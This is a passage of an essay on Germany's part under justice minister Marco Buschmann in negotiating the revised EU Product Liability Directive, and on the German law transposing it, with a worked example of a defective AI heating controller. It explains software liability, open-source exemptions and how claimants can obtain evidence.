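# Marco Buschmann, Germany and the revised EU Product Liability Directive for software and AI

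## Buschmann's ministry and the making of the directive

Marco Buschmann is a German lawyer and a politician in the liberal, business-friendly Free Democratic Party (FDP). He was born in Gelsenkirchen in 1977, practised law at White & Case from 2007 to 2009, and sat in the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 2009 to 2013 and again from 2017 to 2025. On 8 December 2021 he became justice minister in Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats. He left office on 7 November 2024, as the coalition collapsed.

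In those three years the European Union negotiated and adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces its 1985 product liability rules. Under the revised directive, a company whose defective product injures someone, damages their property or destroys their private data must pay for the harm, whether or not it was careless. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Each member state must pass its own law to put the directive into effect, a step known as transposition. Buschmann's successors wrote the German law, which applies from 9 December 2026.

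### Liability with and without fault

Suppose a faulty heating app overheats a boiler and the house burns down. Under fault-based liability, the developer pays only if it acted intentionally or carelessly, so a developer that tested the app with all due care owes nothing. Under strict liability, even a careful developer pays if the app was defective and the defect caused the fire. An app is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires. The developer can still raise some other defences.

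The argument for strict liability, or liability without fault, is about who should bear a risk that nobody can remove entirely. In the recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles) of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Parliament and Council call strict liability the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The German government's bill to transpose the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), gives the more practical reason that the manufacturer is usually in the best position to prevent defects.

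Europe introduced strict liability for products in 1985 with Directive 85/374/EEC, and Germany followed with its Product Liability Act of 15 December 1989. Fault-based liability under the German Civil Code has continued alongside it and covers losses that strict liability does not, such as damage to purely professional property or pure financial loss. The 1989 Act made victims bear the first €500 of property damage and capped a manufacturer's liability for personal injury at €85 million. According to the German government, neither limit mattered much in practice, because courts regularly applied the Civil Code's rules, which have no such limits. The revised directive abolishes both.

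Software fitted the 1985 rules badly because they applied to "movables" and, by express extension, to electricity. A program on a disc came with a movable object, but one downloaded or run on a remote server did not. German law made the problem worse because the Civil Code reserves the word *Sache* (thing) for physical objects, and the 1989 Act defined a product as a movable *Sache*. One reading was that software counted as a product however it was delivered, because the bug and the damage were the same. The other was that legislators who had needed to mention electricity separately had not meant to include other intangibles. In the recitals of the revised directive, Parliament and Council acknowledge that new technologies had caused legal uncertainty, particularly over the meaning of "product".

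### How Germany took part

The European Commission drafts a directive, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on one text. In the Council, officials from the capitals first go through the draft article by article in the working party on civil law. They refer what they cannot settle to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. Coreper agrees a negotiating mandate, which the Council presidency takes into the trilogue, the talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. A minister influences this process mainly by instructing officials, which is why the surviving German papers carry the delegation's name and not Buschmann's.

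In Berlin, one ministry leads on each file and clears the German position with the others. Chancellor Friedrich Merz named the justice ministry as lead in his letter introducing the government's February 2026 bill to transpose the directive. Less direct evidence suggests that the ministry also led during the negotiations of 2022 to 2024. The subject was civil liability, and the Council's secretariat listed "JUSTCIV", its code for civil justice, first on the German papers, ahead of consumer protection and competitiveness.

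Buschmann was minister throughout the directive's negotiation but left before its transposition. The Commission published its proposal on 28 September 2022, and Coreper agreed the Council's mandate on 14 June 2023. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 14 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024, and the Council adopted it on 10 October 2024. The directive was signed on 23 October and entered into force on 8 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Official Journal published it on 18 November, eleven days after Buschmann left office.

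The directive's adoption does not show how Germany voted, because a qualified majority of member states is enough to pass such a directive. The Council issued separate voting results on 10 October 2024, which the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* lists among the documents on the file. Germany's papers from 2022 and 2023 cannot replace those results, or any statement a government may attach to its vote, because they predate the trilogue and do not commit Germany to voting for or against.

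### The German position in December 2022

Germany's delegation circulated its first comments on 14 December 2022, eleven weeks after the proposal, in the three-page *German Non Paper Product Liability Directive* (2022). A non-paper is an informal paper in which a government sets out its views during EU negotiations. This one covers only the proposal's first ten articles.

The delegation welcomed the modernisation of the 1985 rules in general terms and named two aims, a high level of consumer protection and no "unreasonable burdens for the economy". It also entered a general scrutiny reservation, which a government usually does when it is still examining a proposal and does not yet consider itself bound. The delegation wrote that consultations within the government and with interested groups would continue for some time and that its position might change.

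After this cautious opening, the delegation supported including software, but had questions about source code. It wanted to make evidence easier for claimants to obtain and asked for a clearer boundary with the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal on fault-based claims. The delegation also raised two smaller points unrelated to technology. It suggested considering whether some legal persons should be able to claim too, such as a civil law partnership through which spouses hold their house, and it wanted the text to make clear that national rules on non-material damage, such as pain and suffering, would continue to apply.

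The first of these two suggestions failed. Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives only natural persons a right to compensation. The second matches Article 6, which covers non-material losses as far as national law compensates them. This match is weak evidence of influence, though, because other governments may well have asked for the same thing.

The paper favours claimants more than its opening suggests. Although the FDP led the ministry, none of the paper's concrete requests outside the passage on medicines would have reduced what a producer owes, and several would have increased it. But these comments were preliminary, covered only part of the proposal, and were made on behalf of a three-party government in which the FDP was the smallest partner, so they do not show what Buschmann privately preferred.

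### Medicines and a date in 1985

The passage on medicines concerned priority for Germany's own liability rules, and in March 2023 the German delegation devoted a second paper to the subject, the *Non-paper on special liability systems*. Germany introduced these rules, sections 84 and following of the Medicinal Products Act, in 1976 in response to the thalidomide scandal, in which a medicine had caused deaths and severe birth defects in the 1960s. Pharmaceutical companies must have liability cover, which German insurers provide through a "pharma pool", so that injured patients can always claim from someone able to pay. In its first paper the delegation had also stressed that the regime allows courts to weigh a medicine's risks against its benefits. It presented the regime as a balance between patients and manufacturers and wanted that balance kept.

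The revised directive put this at risk because it aims at full harmonisation, which means that national law may be neither stricter nor more lenient within the directive's scope. The Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, made an exception for any rights under a special liability system "that existed in national law on 30 July 1985", when the old directive took effect.

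Germany's medicines regime predates 1985, but the delegation saw two gaps in the exception for regimes that existed then. First, Germany had amended its regime several times since 1976 and expected to do so again, and the exception did not clearly cover later versions. Second, leaving a patient's special rights "unaffected" could mean that the patient has those rights in addition to a claim under the directive. Germany wanted the special regime to displace the general one, as a *lex specialis*, the more specific law that overrides the more general.

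A second German statute, the Genetic Engineering Act, was too recent for the exception. Since 1990 it has denied the development-risk defence to authorised manufacturers of products with genetically modified organisms, such as food made from modified maize. Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The 1985 directive let each state decide whether to offer the defence, but the Commission's proposal would have required every state to offer it. The German delegation objected that genetic engineering may cause damage that nobody could foresee during development, and that the victims should still have a claim.

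The delegation proposed changing the exception's date to cover special systems in existence when the revised directive entered into force, which would have saved both statutes and similar ones in other member states. It also wanted Recital 10 to add that states may go on amending such systems "to keep them viable in the future". Beyond these existing systems, it supported full harmonisation.

Germany did not get the change it wanted to the date in Article 2(4)(c) of the European Union directive, which still refers to 30 July 1985. It got most of what it wanted on amendments, but only in a recital, which guides interpretation and creates no right of its own. The final recital 10 permits changes to special systems for medicines, provided they do not undermine the effectiveness of the directive's liability system or its objectives. That proviso leaves the Court of Justice of the EU room to object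 to a particular amendment. Germany can keep its genetic engineering rule under Article 18, which allows a state to keep existing measures that exclude the development-risk defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state may also introduce new measures of this kind for specific categories of products, if they serve the public interest and are proportionate.

The final text is no clearer than the draft about which liability regime takes priority. Article 2 protects the injured person's rights under the special regime but does not specify whether a state may exclude the general claim. The German legislature has excluded it anyway for injuries from medicines that fall under the special regime, in section 21 of the new Act, which carries over a rule from the 1989 Act. The federal government treats Article 2 and recital 10 as sufficient authority for this in its explanatory notes.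 On its reading, a patient cannot use the general Act if the medicines regime applies in principle, even if the claim under that regime fails. The general Act does apply where a statute excludes or limits the medicines liability itself, as German law did for certain Covid-19 vaccines. Germany asked in 2022 for wording that would have put section 21 beyond dispute, but the final text does not quite achieve that.

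### The German law

Volker Wissing took over the justice ministry from Buschmann in November 2024, and Stefanie Hubig, a Social Democrat, followed in May 2025. Her ministry published a draft law on 11 September 2025. It was about 50% longer than the old Act, according to reuschlaw's *The Product Liability Directive in German law*. The cabinet approved the bill on 17 December. Merz sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, as the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025).

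In its response of 30 January 2026, the Bundesrat raised the same concern about business costs that Germany had voiced in Brussels three years earlier. It expected higher burdens for manufacturers, especially component makers, but accepted that these followed from the duty to transpose the directive. The federal government called the extra burden moderate and promised to monitor the effects and, if necessary, seek changes at EU level.

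By then the German government had little room to make its own choices, because the directive fully harmonised the law. The Bundesrat wanted the Act to state that a business does not become a product's manufacturer merely by installing or repairing it. The government agreed with the aim but rejected the amendment, partly because it would have introduced terms with no equivalent in the directive. The main choices had to be made earlier, when the directive was negotiated and Buschmann was in office.

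The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm briefing *Germany* (A&O Shearman, 2026). The legal affairs committee held a public hearing on 13 April, and *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the final vote for 8 October. The bill passed, and the governing coalition celebrated its adoption the next day in a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Before a German statute can take effect, the federal president must also sign it and it must be published in the Federal Law Gazette. On 1 December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported that the new rules would apply from 9 December, but it linked to the Bundestag's page on the vote rather than to a gazette entry.

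As first published, the directive left a gap for products placed on the market on 9 December 2026. It applied to products placed on the market after that day, while the old directive continued to apply to those placed on the market before it. A correction of 7 May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", the cutoff the German government had already used in its bill. Products placed on the market by the end of 8 December stay under the 1989 Act. Older software comes under the new law only if it is modified substantially enough to make it a new product, which an ordinary update does not do.

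## Software, AI and open-source code as products

Both the revised directive and the German bill make software a product, but neither defines it. The omission is deliberate. The European Commission's *Non-paper on digital elements of the proposal for a new PLD* (Product Liability Directive, 2023) explains that a definition written in the 1990s would have covered a "computer program" but missed today's operating systems, phone apps and AI systems. The directive does define related terms, which determine who is liable when a program causes harm.

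### Products and their parts

Article 4 of the European Union directive defines products as all movables, including electricity, raw materials, software and digital manufacturing files such as the template for a 3D-printed part. Recital 13 treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Software is a product whether it is stored on a device, run in the cloud or supplied as a rented service. The Commission compared rented software to an aircraft. Passengers buy a flight, which is a service, but a defective plane is still a product.

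The *German Non Paper* (2022), from the German delegation to the Council of the EU, welcomed the draft's coverage of software however a company supplies it. It was less satisfied with the draft's terminology, which did not clearly separate software from updates, manufacturing files, source code and "related services".

A related service is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a related service as a component, which is any item, physical or not, that is built into a product or connected to it. If the product's manufacturer builds in or connects a component, or agrees to someone else doing so, and the component makes the product defective, the manufacturer and the component's supplier are both liable. Internet access is not a related service because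 the manufacturer does not control it, but a car that becomes dangerous whenever it loses its connection may itself be defective.

The German delegation asked whether a traffic-data service is defective when it supplies wrong data, or only when it supplies none. The directive's final text does not settle this. In the notes to its bill, the German government gives only the easier example, in which a navigation service's failure causes a self-driving car to crash and both the carmaker and the service provider are liable. The courts will have to decide whether one wrong traffic report is enough to make a service defective.

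### When software is defective

Courts judge whether a product is as safe as a person may expect by the expectations of the public at large, not those of the particular victim. They consider all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, the safety rules for that kind of product and any misuse the manufacturer should foresee, such as misuse by children. A warning label does not make a dangerous product safe. The release of a newer version does not by itself make the older one defective.

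For AI, the most important circumstance is a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The product legally becomes a new one if learning changes its performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Safety legislation for a particular kind of product may set a different threshold.

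Weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective. If a burglar exploits such a defect to hack a smart lock, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the burglar. But a court may reduce it if the owner carelessly failed to install an update that would have fixed the defect.

### Which damage counts

Even a plainly defective product leads to compensation only for certain kinds of harm.

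| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| People | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm | Distress without such harm |
| Property | Property in private or mixed use | The defective product itself; property used only for work |
| Data | Destroyed or corrupted private data | Data used for work, even in part; data leaks |
| Other | | Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy, discrimination |

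The directive covers property used for both work and private purposes, but not data used for both. If a faulty charger burns a laptop that its owner uses at work and at home, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for any files on it that were also used for work. The reason given in Recital 22 is the risk of too many lawsuits. Parliament proposed addressing the same risk with a €1,000 threshold for lost data, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), a table comparing the institutions' negotiating texts. Owners also get no compensation for the loss of private files that they can restore free of charge from a backup.

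Other laws may still cover what this one leaves out. Whether the gaps matter for governing AI is a separate question, taken up later.

### Control after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer's responsibility was largely fixed when the product went on the market. This made sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer cannot change after it leaves the factory, but not for a phone or a connected boiler, which the manufacturer can still update. The revised directive addresses this with the concept of the manufacturer's control. In 2022, the German delegation asked how long this control lasts and how to determine it, particularly for software updates.

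Parliament's recital tied control after the sale to the manufacturer's decision to supply updates or let someone else supply them, while the Council's required only the technical ability to do so. The final definition follows the Council's approach, so a manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through a third party. It also has control over any change or addition that it makes or agrees to. Merely leaving a socket or software interface open for other companies' products does not count as agreement.

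A manufacturer with control over a product largely loses two defences. The first normally lets it escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose only after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, namely software, a related service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety.

The revised directive keeps the development-risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not just what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. For a product such as a kettle, the relevant knowledge is what was accessible on the day it went on the market, but later knowledge also counts if the manufacturer still controls the product. The Commission's example was a self-learning robot with a flawed algorithm that nobody could have detected at first.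 If the manufacturer can still correct the algorithm when the flaw becomes discoverable, it cannot rely on the flaw having been undetectable when the robot was sold.

Sections 8 and 9 of the German bill make the same connection. According to the government's notes, if the manufacturer still controls the product when the damage occurs, the court judges the product by the standards of that day.

Manufacturers can fairly object that they set a price once but remain liable for years as threats change. A small firm may lose money on every update for an eight-year-old device. Because liability depends on whether the firm is able to provide updates, it cannot end that liability simply by announcing that support is over. The government argues that a manufacturer that can still send updates can still prevent damage. This is the ordinary reason for strict liability, applied to a longer period.

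Claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, and only a substantial modification restarts the period. A manufacturer is also not responsible for an update that the owner never installs. Under Recital 51, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that withholds a safety update has to pay for the resulting damage. The German notes call updating an *Obliegenheit*, a legal term for something that a person cannot be sued to do but bears the consequences of neglecting.

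On balance the justification holds, at least for companies that choose to stay connected to the products they have sold. It is weaker at the end of a product's life. A manufacturer that permanently gives up the ability to send updates may also end its control over the product, so the rule could reward shutting down the update channel. The manufacturer would still be liable for defects that existed at that moment. Other EU law may require it to keep providing updates, and the Commission expected its proposed Cyber Resilience Act to influence how much safety courts demand.

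The Bundesrat raised a narrower objection to section 9(2) of the bill, which seemed to take away the later-defect defence whenever the manufacturer kept any control over the product and the fault lay in software. The directive requires the faulty software itself to be within the manufacturer's control. If a television maker can update its own operating system and the owner installs an unrelated app that causes a fire, the maker might be unable, under the bill's wording, to argue that the defect came later. The Bundesrat wanted the clause changed to prevent liability beyond what the directive requires. Since the directive allows no stricter national rules, German courts should read the clause narrowly in any case.

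### Source code

Source code is the text programmers write, from which a running program is made. The Commission's proposal excluded it from the definition of a product, as "pure information". The German delegation saw that if a programming mistake caused an accident, the manufacturer might try to avoid liability by arguing that the defect lay solely in the source code, for which nobody was liable. The delegation accepted that source code might not be a product in itself, but wanted it to be clear that mistakes in it do not free manufacturers from liability for defective software.

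Parliament's negotiating text kept the Commission's sentence. The Council of the EU replaced it with a broader exclusion of information, including the content of media files and e-books and "the mere source code of software". The Council's wording is now in recital 13. The German version, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Richtlinie über die Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (2024), uses *reiner Quellcode*, "pure source code".

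The word "mere" matters because code printed in a textbook is information, but the same code running in a boiler is part of a product. The only question under Article 7 is then whether that product is safe, wherever the mistake began, and none of the defences in Article 11 concerns source code. Code can also be covered as a component, which need not be a product in its own right. The final text therefore meets the German concern in substance, though without the explicit sentence the delegation wanted. The Council's table does not record which government proposed the change, so German influence is plausible but unproven.

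### The open-source exception

Free and open-source software has public source code, and anyone may use it, change it and pass it on. Volunteers write much of it, and they could hardly publish anything if they risked strict liability for every program that someone later built on it. The Commission's proposal already exempted such software if it was developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but only in a recital. In the final directive, the exception is in Article 2(2) and therefore binds the courts.

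The article may not be strictly necessary. As the Council's negotiating text pointed out, non-commercial software is by definition never placed on the market, so there would be no liability for it anyway. But volunteers can rely on an explicit exception more easily than on an inference from several definitions.

The final recital 14 also goes further than the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2023), a separate paper with the same title as the comparison table. The Council's secretariat circulated this paper, in which the Commission combined Parliament's and the Council's wording, on 8 December 2023. Under the final recital, contributing to open-source software or posting it in an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market, unless this happens in the course of a commercial activity. Non-profit organisations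 are in principle also outside the directive, with the same exception.

None of this is evidence that Germany, let alone Buschmann personally, proposed the open-source exception. The exception was in the Commission's proposal before Germany commented, and the German paper of December 2022 does not mention open source. The negotiating tables attribute the later wording to the institutions, not to individual governments.

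The directive also covers products that a business supplies free of charge, so giving software away does not by itself make it non-commercial. Under Recital 14, software is clearly commercial if it is supplied in exchange for a price, or for personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free weather app that sells its users' locations to advertisers is therefore commercial, even if its code is open source. The recital is less clear about a company that publishes a program for free and earns its money from support contracts.

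A company that builds free code into a product and sells it is liable for that code as it is for the rest of the product. The formal reason, set out in Recital 15, is that the company, not the volunteer who wrote the code, places it on the market. The practical reason is that the company chose the code, could have tested it and profits from it. If the company could blame the volunteer, who is exempt, the victim would have nobody to claim from.

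The German bill exempts non-commercial open-source software in two places. Section 2 lists software as a product, "except free and open-source software" that does not come from a business activity. This exception would not have been enough on its own, because the supplier of a component can be liable even if the component is not a product. Section 4 therefore adds that the producer of such software is not liable as a component manufacturer either. In the directive, a second rule is unnecessary because Article 2(2) excludes such software from its scope.

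### A heating controller and a frozen house

Suppose a family buys an AI heating controller that goes on the market in 2027. It learns when people are at home and lowers the temperature when they are out. Its weather module uses a free library that a volunteer maintains. In January 2029 the manufacturer sends out an update with a new version of the library, which misreads negative temperatures. While the family is away, the controller turns the heating off, and the pipes freeze and burst. Repairing the pipes and floors costs €8,000.

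The manufacturer is liable for all of it if the family can prove what happened, which the next section covers. The product is defective because people are entitled to expect a heating controller not to let a house freeze. The manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that the controller worked perfectly in 2027, because its own update caused the defect. The development-risk defence would require proof that nobody could have discovered the mistake, and it would fail if a simple test at minus five degrees would have revealed it. The volunteer owes nothing under these rules. The family cannot claim the price of the controller.

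If the library came from a software company that charged for it, that company would also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The family could demand the full €8,000 from either the library's producer or the controller's manufacturer, though only once, and the two companies would then divide the cost between themselves. The library's producer could avoid liability if the defect was due to the controller's design or to the instructions the producer had received. If the producer was a micro or small enterprise, the controller's manufacturer might also have waived by contract its right to recover the money from it, but this would not affect the family's claim.

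Openly published model weights are harder to classify. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and the directive does not mention them. Suppose the controller's predictions come from a faulty model whose weights a large AI company has put online for anyone to download. Recital 14 describes open-source software as software whose source code is open and which everyone is free to use, change and redistribute. Weights under a licence that forbids certain uses would probably not fit this description, and it is uncertain whether weights published without the training code would.

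Even under a fully free licence, the exception applies only outside commercial activity. A university laboratory would probably qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services might not, since recital 26 treats even free products from a sponsoring campaign as commercial. Arguing that weights, like source code, are mere information would not help the company much, because an intangible item can be a component without being a product. The controller's manufacturer is liable to the family either way, so the dispute matters to the family only if that manufacturer is insolvent. It matters to the manufacturer because it will want to share the cost of compensation.

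Finally, if the same defect in the controller caused pipes to burst in an office building, the owner would have no claim under the directive, because the building is used only for professional purposes. If the owner were a company, the claim would also fail because only natural persons can claim. A dentist who owns a house and lives above the practice could claim, because the house is in mixed use. The office owner would have to rely on a contract or on fault-based liability, and show that the manufacturer broke a promise or was careless in testing its update.

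## Proving a defect in software

The family with the burst pipes knows that the heating went off during a frost, but not why. The explanation is in the manufacturer's logs, test records and code. Yet Article 10 of the revised directive requires the family to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but it still loses if it cannot show what the software did.

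The directive therefore gives claimants access to the manufacturer's evidence. In some situations it also creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court treats a fact as proved unless the manufacturer disproves it.

### Access to the manufacturer's evidence

Claimants can ask for disclosure only once they have sued, and they must first present facts and evidence that make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal. This includes documents that the defendant must first compile from information it already holds, according to the German government's notes on its bill, which cite a 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice. For example, a manufacturer with temperature readings on one server and boiler commands on another cannot refuse to disclose them together because nobody has combined them before.

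The disclosure order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must also consider the interests of third parties, such as a supplier whose code is in the product. If a layperson could not understand the raw evidence, the court can require an understandable version, provided the cost is reasonable. A manufacturer can also obtain evidence it needs for its defence from the claimant. The Commission's proposal did not include this right, as the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner points out in the *Gutachtliche Stellungnahme* (2026), an expert opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee.

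Disclosure can include trade secrets, but the court must be able to protect them, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can do this for information that might be a trade secret, without first deciding whether it is one.

### When a court presumes a defect

Article 10 contains five presumptions, and the defendant may rebut each of them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
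|---|---|
| The defendant disobeys a disclosure order | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm, in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever was too difficult to prove |

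Breach of a safety rule supports a presumption of defect only if the rule is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A family whose pipes have frozen cannot rely on the heating controller's breach of a rule against electric shocks. Wagner also sees a contradiction, because a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective by definition, yet under Article 10 the same breach creates only a presumption of defect. The difference matters because a manufacturer can rebut a presumption, for instance by showing that the product was safe in some other way, but cannot rebut a definition. Wagner expects the Court of Justice to resolve the point and thinks the German legislature was right not to try.

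Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Under recital 47, courts should assess the causal link mainly by looking at similar cases. These should become easier to find in Germany because the bill requires appeal courts to publish their final judgments under the new Act.

The last presumption matters most for AI. To judge whether proof is excessively difficult, the court considers the kind of product, the technology, such as machine learning, and the data that the claimant would have to analyse. The claimant has to explain the difficulty but need not prove it. The claimant must still prove that a defect or causal link is likely, which is a lower standard of proof than usual, but the bill does not define "likely" as a percentage.

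### What Germany asked for

In December 2022 the German delegation asked why the Commission had made disclosure a matter for the courts instead of creating a duty under substantive law. Such a duty would exist whether or not anyone had sued, so the family could demand the records from the manufacturer before deciding what to do.

The delegation argued that a substantive duty would be easier for many member states to introduce than a new court procedure, because they have no disclosure stage before trial. It also argued that the duty would let injured people use what they had learned to decide whether to sue, since having to go to court just to find out about a product could be a significant burden for individuals.

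This request failed, and Article 9 applies only once a lawsuit is pending. But Article 9(7) allows national rules on disclosure before trial, so Germany could still have introduced them itself. The government's 2026 bill does not introduce any.

In its second request, the delegation asked for the text to make clear that "mandatory safety requirements" include documentation requirements, such as those in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. Missing records would then be enough for a presumption of defect. The Commission's draft already presumed a defect if a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence "at its disposal". But a company that had never kept the required records would have nothing to withhold, and might end up better off than one that had documented its mistakes.

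Germany got part of the clarification it wanted. Recital 46 extends the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of recording how they operate. It does not mention other missing documents, such as a test report or a risk assessment. A manufacturer could also argue that a duty to keep such documents exists to help authorities supervise companies, not to prevent the harm in question. The claimant could reply that people who must write down test results are more likely to notice a dangerous one. The article supports either reading, and the full clarification would have settled the matter.

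The delegation also asked for an incentive to obey disclosure orders. The final text includes one, but the draft already did, so its inclusion is not evidence of German influence.

### The family's claim

The family can start with the plumber's report, the repair bills, the weather data and the date of the January update. These should make the claim plausible enough for disclosure. They may even come close to proving an obvious malfunction, since a heating controller should not turn the heating off in a frost. But a power cut or a broken boiler would also have frozen the pipes, so the family must first show that the controller was responsible. If the boiler keeps its own record of commands, that record may be enough to show this.

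Otherwise the family can ask for the controller's readings and commands from those days, the test records for the update, and complaints from other customers. It would probably not get the manufacturer's entire code, because less is enough. It does not need a court order for the weather library, because the code is public and an expert can run it with minus five degrees as the input.

If the manufacturer has logs and withholds them despite an order, the court presumes a defect. The manufacturer can still try to prove that the controller worked properly, but it would have to either produce the logs or do without the best evidence.

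If the logs never existed, the manufacturer has not disobeyed any order, and the result depends on whether the law required the controller to keep them. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, which an ordinary home heating controller probably is not. The family would have to rely on the rule for complex cases. It could argue that nobody can now reconstruct what a self-learning system did that night, and then use the library's reproducible error, the timing of the update and any similar failures in other homes to show that a defect is likely. That would probably suffice. Without the public code or other affected customers, the family could lose its case because the logs are missing, a gap the German delegation had tried to close.

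Once the court accepts the defect, the causal link is easier to establish, because burst pipes are typical of heating that fails in a frost. The presumption does not extend to the damage itself, so the family must prove the €8,000 under the ordinary rules. The German government justifies this limit by pointing out that the manufacturer knows more than the family about the controller, but not about the cost of new floors.

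### German procedure and its critics

Sections 19 and 20 of the government's original bill closely follow Articles 9 and 10 of the directive. Hausding reported that the legal affairs committee issued a report and a recommendation before the October vote. But in the rules on evidence, the committee had real choices only over disclosure before trial and the handling of secrets.

In its notes on how the rules fit into German procedure, the government takes the test for plausibility from a 2023 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice on cartel damages. The claimant must set out all the elements of the claim coherently and point to concrete signs that give it a certain probability. The government classifies the rule for complex cases as a lower standard of proof, not a presumption in the technical sense, but the defendant may rebut the result either way.

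The written statements in *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) show that the experts at the committee's hearing disagreed about whom these rules favour. Julian Kulaga submitted the objections of the DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce and industry. The DIHK fears that competitors could hide behind a claimant to obtain design drawings and technical files. A court can declare such material confidential, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must always have access. The court can punish misuse with a fine of up to €100,000 or up to six months' detention, but the DIHK notes that many secrets are worth more than the maximum fine.

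The DIHK therefore wants an in-camera procedure, in which only the court or a neutral expert sees the secret. It cites France and Austria as models. Wagner, who otherwise defends the bill, calls this reform urgent. It would limit claimants' right to be heard, but in Wagner's view it would also help them enforce their claims. He argues that EU law on trade secrets does not prevent this, because its rule that each party must have access covers only disputes about the secrets themselves.

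In software cases, an in-camera procedure could put claimants at a considerable disadvantage. The parties may agree on what a log contains but disagree about what it means, and a family whose own expert cannot see the log has to trust the court's expert. Such a procedure is easier to justify for a manufacturer's core algorithm than for a log of what one controller did in one house.

The DIHK's other main complaint is that the rules in effect reverse the burden of proof. It says that a company that discloses too little faces a presumption of defect and loses the case. That is an overstatement, since the claimant must still prove the damage and the causal link, and the company can rebut the presumption. The DIHK's concern about paperwork is more convincing. A record of a failed test can look damning in court unless the company also recorded how it fixed the problem, so careful companies will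 document more, whether or not the law requires it.

The Bundesrat had raised similar concerns in January 2026. The federal government replied that disclosure covers only existing evidence and creates no new duty to document anything. It also rejected two amendments that would have expressly banned searches for irrelevant facts and required claimants to describe the evidence they want as precisely as they reasonably can. In its view, courts must already refuse vague requests because disclosure has to be relevant, necessary and proportionate.

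The government's cost estimate is harder to defend. It expects disclosure to cost all companies together about €26,000 a year and the state courts about €35,000, assuming that claimants request disclosure in only a tenth of cases and that each request takes a court half an hour on average. The Bundesrat objected that claimants lose nothing by asking and that half an hour would barely cover the formalities. The government kept its figures because there have been few product liability cases so far, although the new rules are meant to make such cases easier to bring.

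The DIHK criticised the Commission's proposal on 9 December 2022, five days before the German delegation circulated its claimant-friendly requests on evidence, although Wagner thinks most of the business objections came too late.

The consumer federation vzbv makes the opposite complaint. Writing for it in Kulaga and colleagues, Felix Methmann calls for a right to information before trial, modelled on German competition law and enforceable in court. Germany had requested essentially the same thing in 2022. Wagner sees little practical need for such a right. He argues that manufacturers already have a reason to show their evidence early, because they know a court can order disclosure later and they want to deter hopeless lawsuits.

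A manufacturer whose records clear it has a reason to disclose them. One with incriminating records does not, and one with valuable secrets may withhold its records even if it did nothing wrong. The family cannot tell these cases apart without suing, and in Germany the losing side normally pays both sides' costs. For a claim of €8,000, this risk could well deter the family from suing, so the delegation's 2022 argument still holds.

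The vzbv also wants claimants to have access to the files of market surveillance authorities, which may know of similar accidents. Wagner finds the idea natural but doubts that the directive permits it. The vzbv reads recital 43 as leaving rules on third parties outside the directive. If that reading is right, Germany would be free to grant this access.

The new right to disclosure covers only claims under the new Act. The owner of the office building with burst pipes has to prove carelessness and so needs the manufacturer's test records even more than the family does, but cannot use section 19 to get them. Wagner calls such distinctions absurd and wants one disclosure rule for all civil cases. The AI Liability Directive would have given claimants access to evidence in fault-based claims over AI, but the Commission withdrew it.

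## Liability as a way of governing AI

A company that expects to pay when a faulty update causes damage, such as a burst pipe, has a reason to test its updates. Liability can therefore govern how companies build AI as well as compensate the people it harms. The main alternative is a law that sets duties in advance, such as the EU's AI Act. Buschmann spoke publicly about the AI Act, but apparently not about liability for AI.

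### Buschmann's remarks on AI and digital regulation

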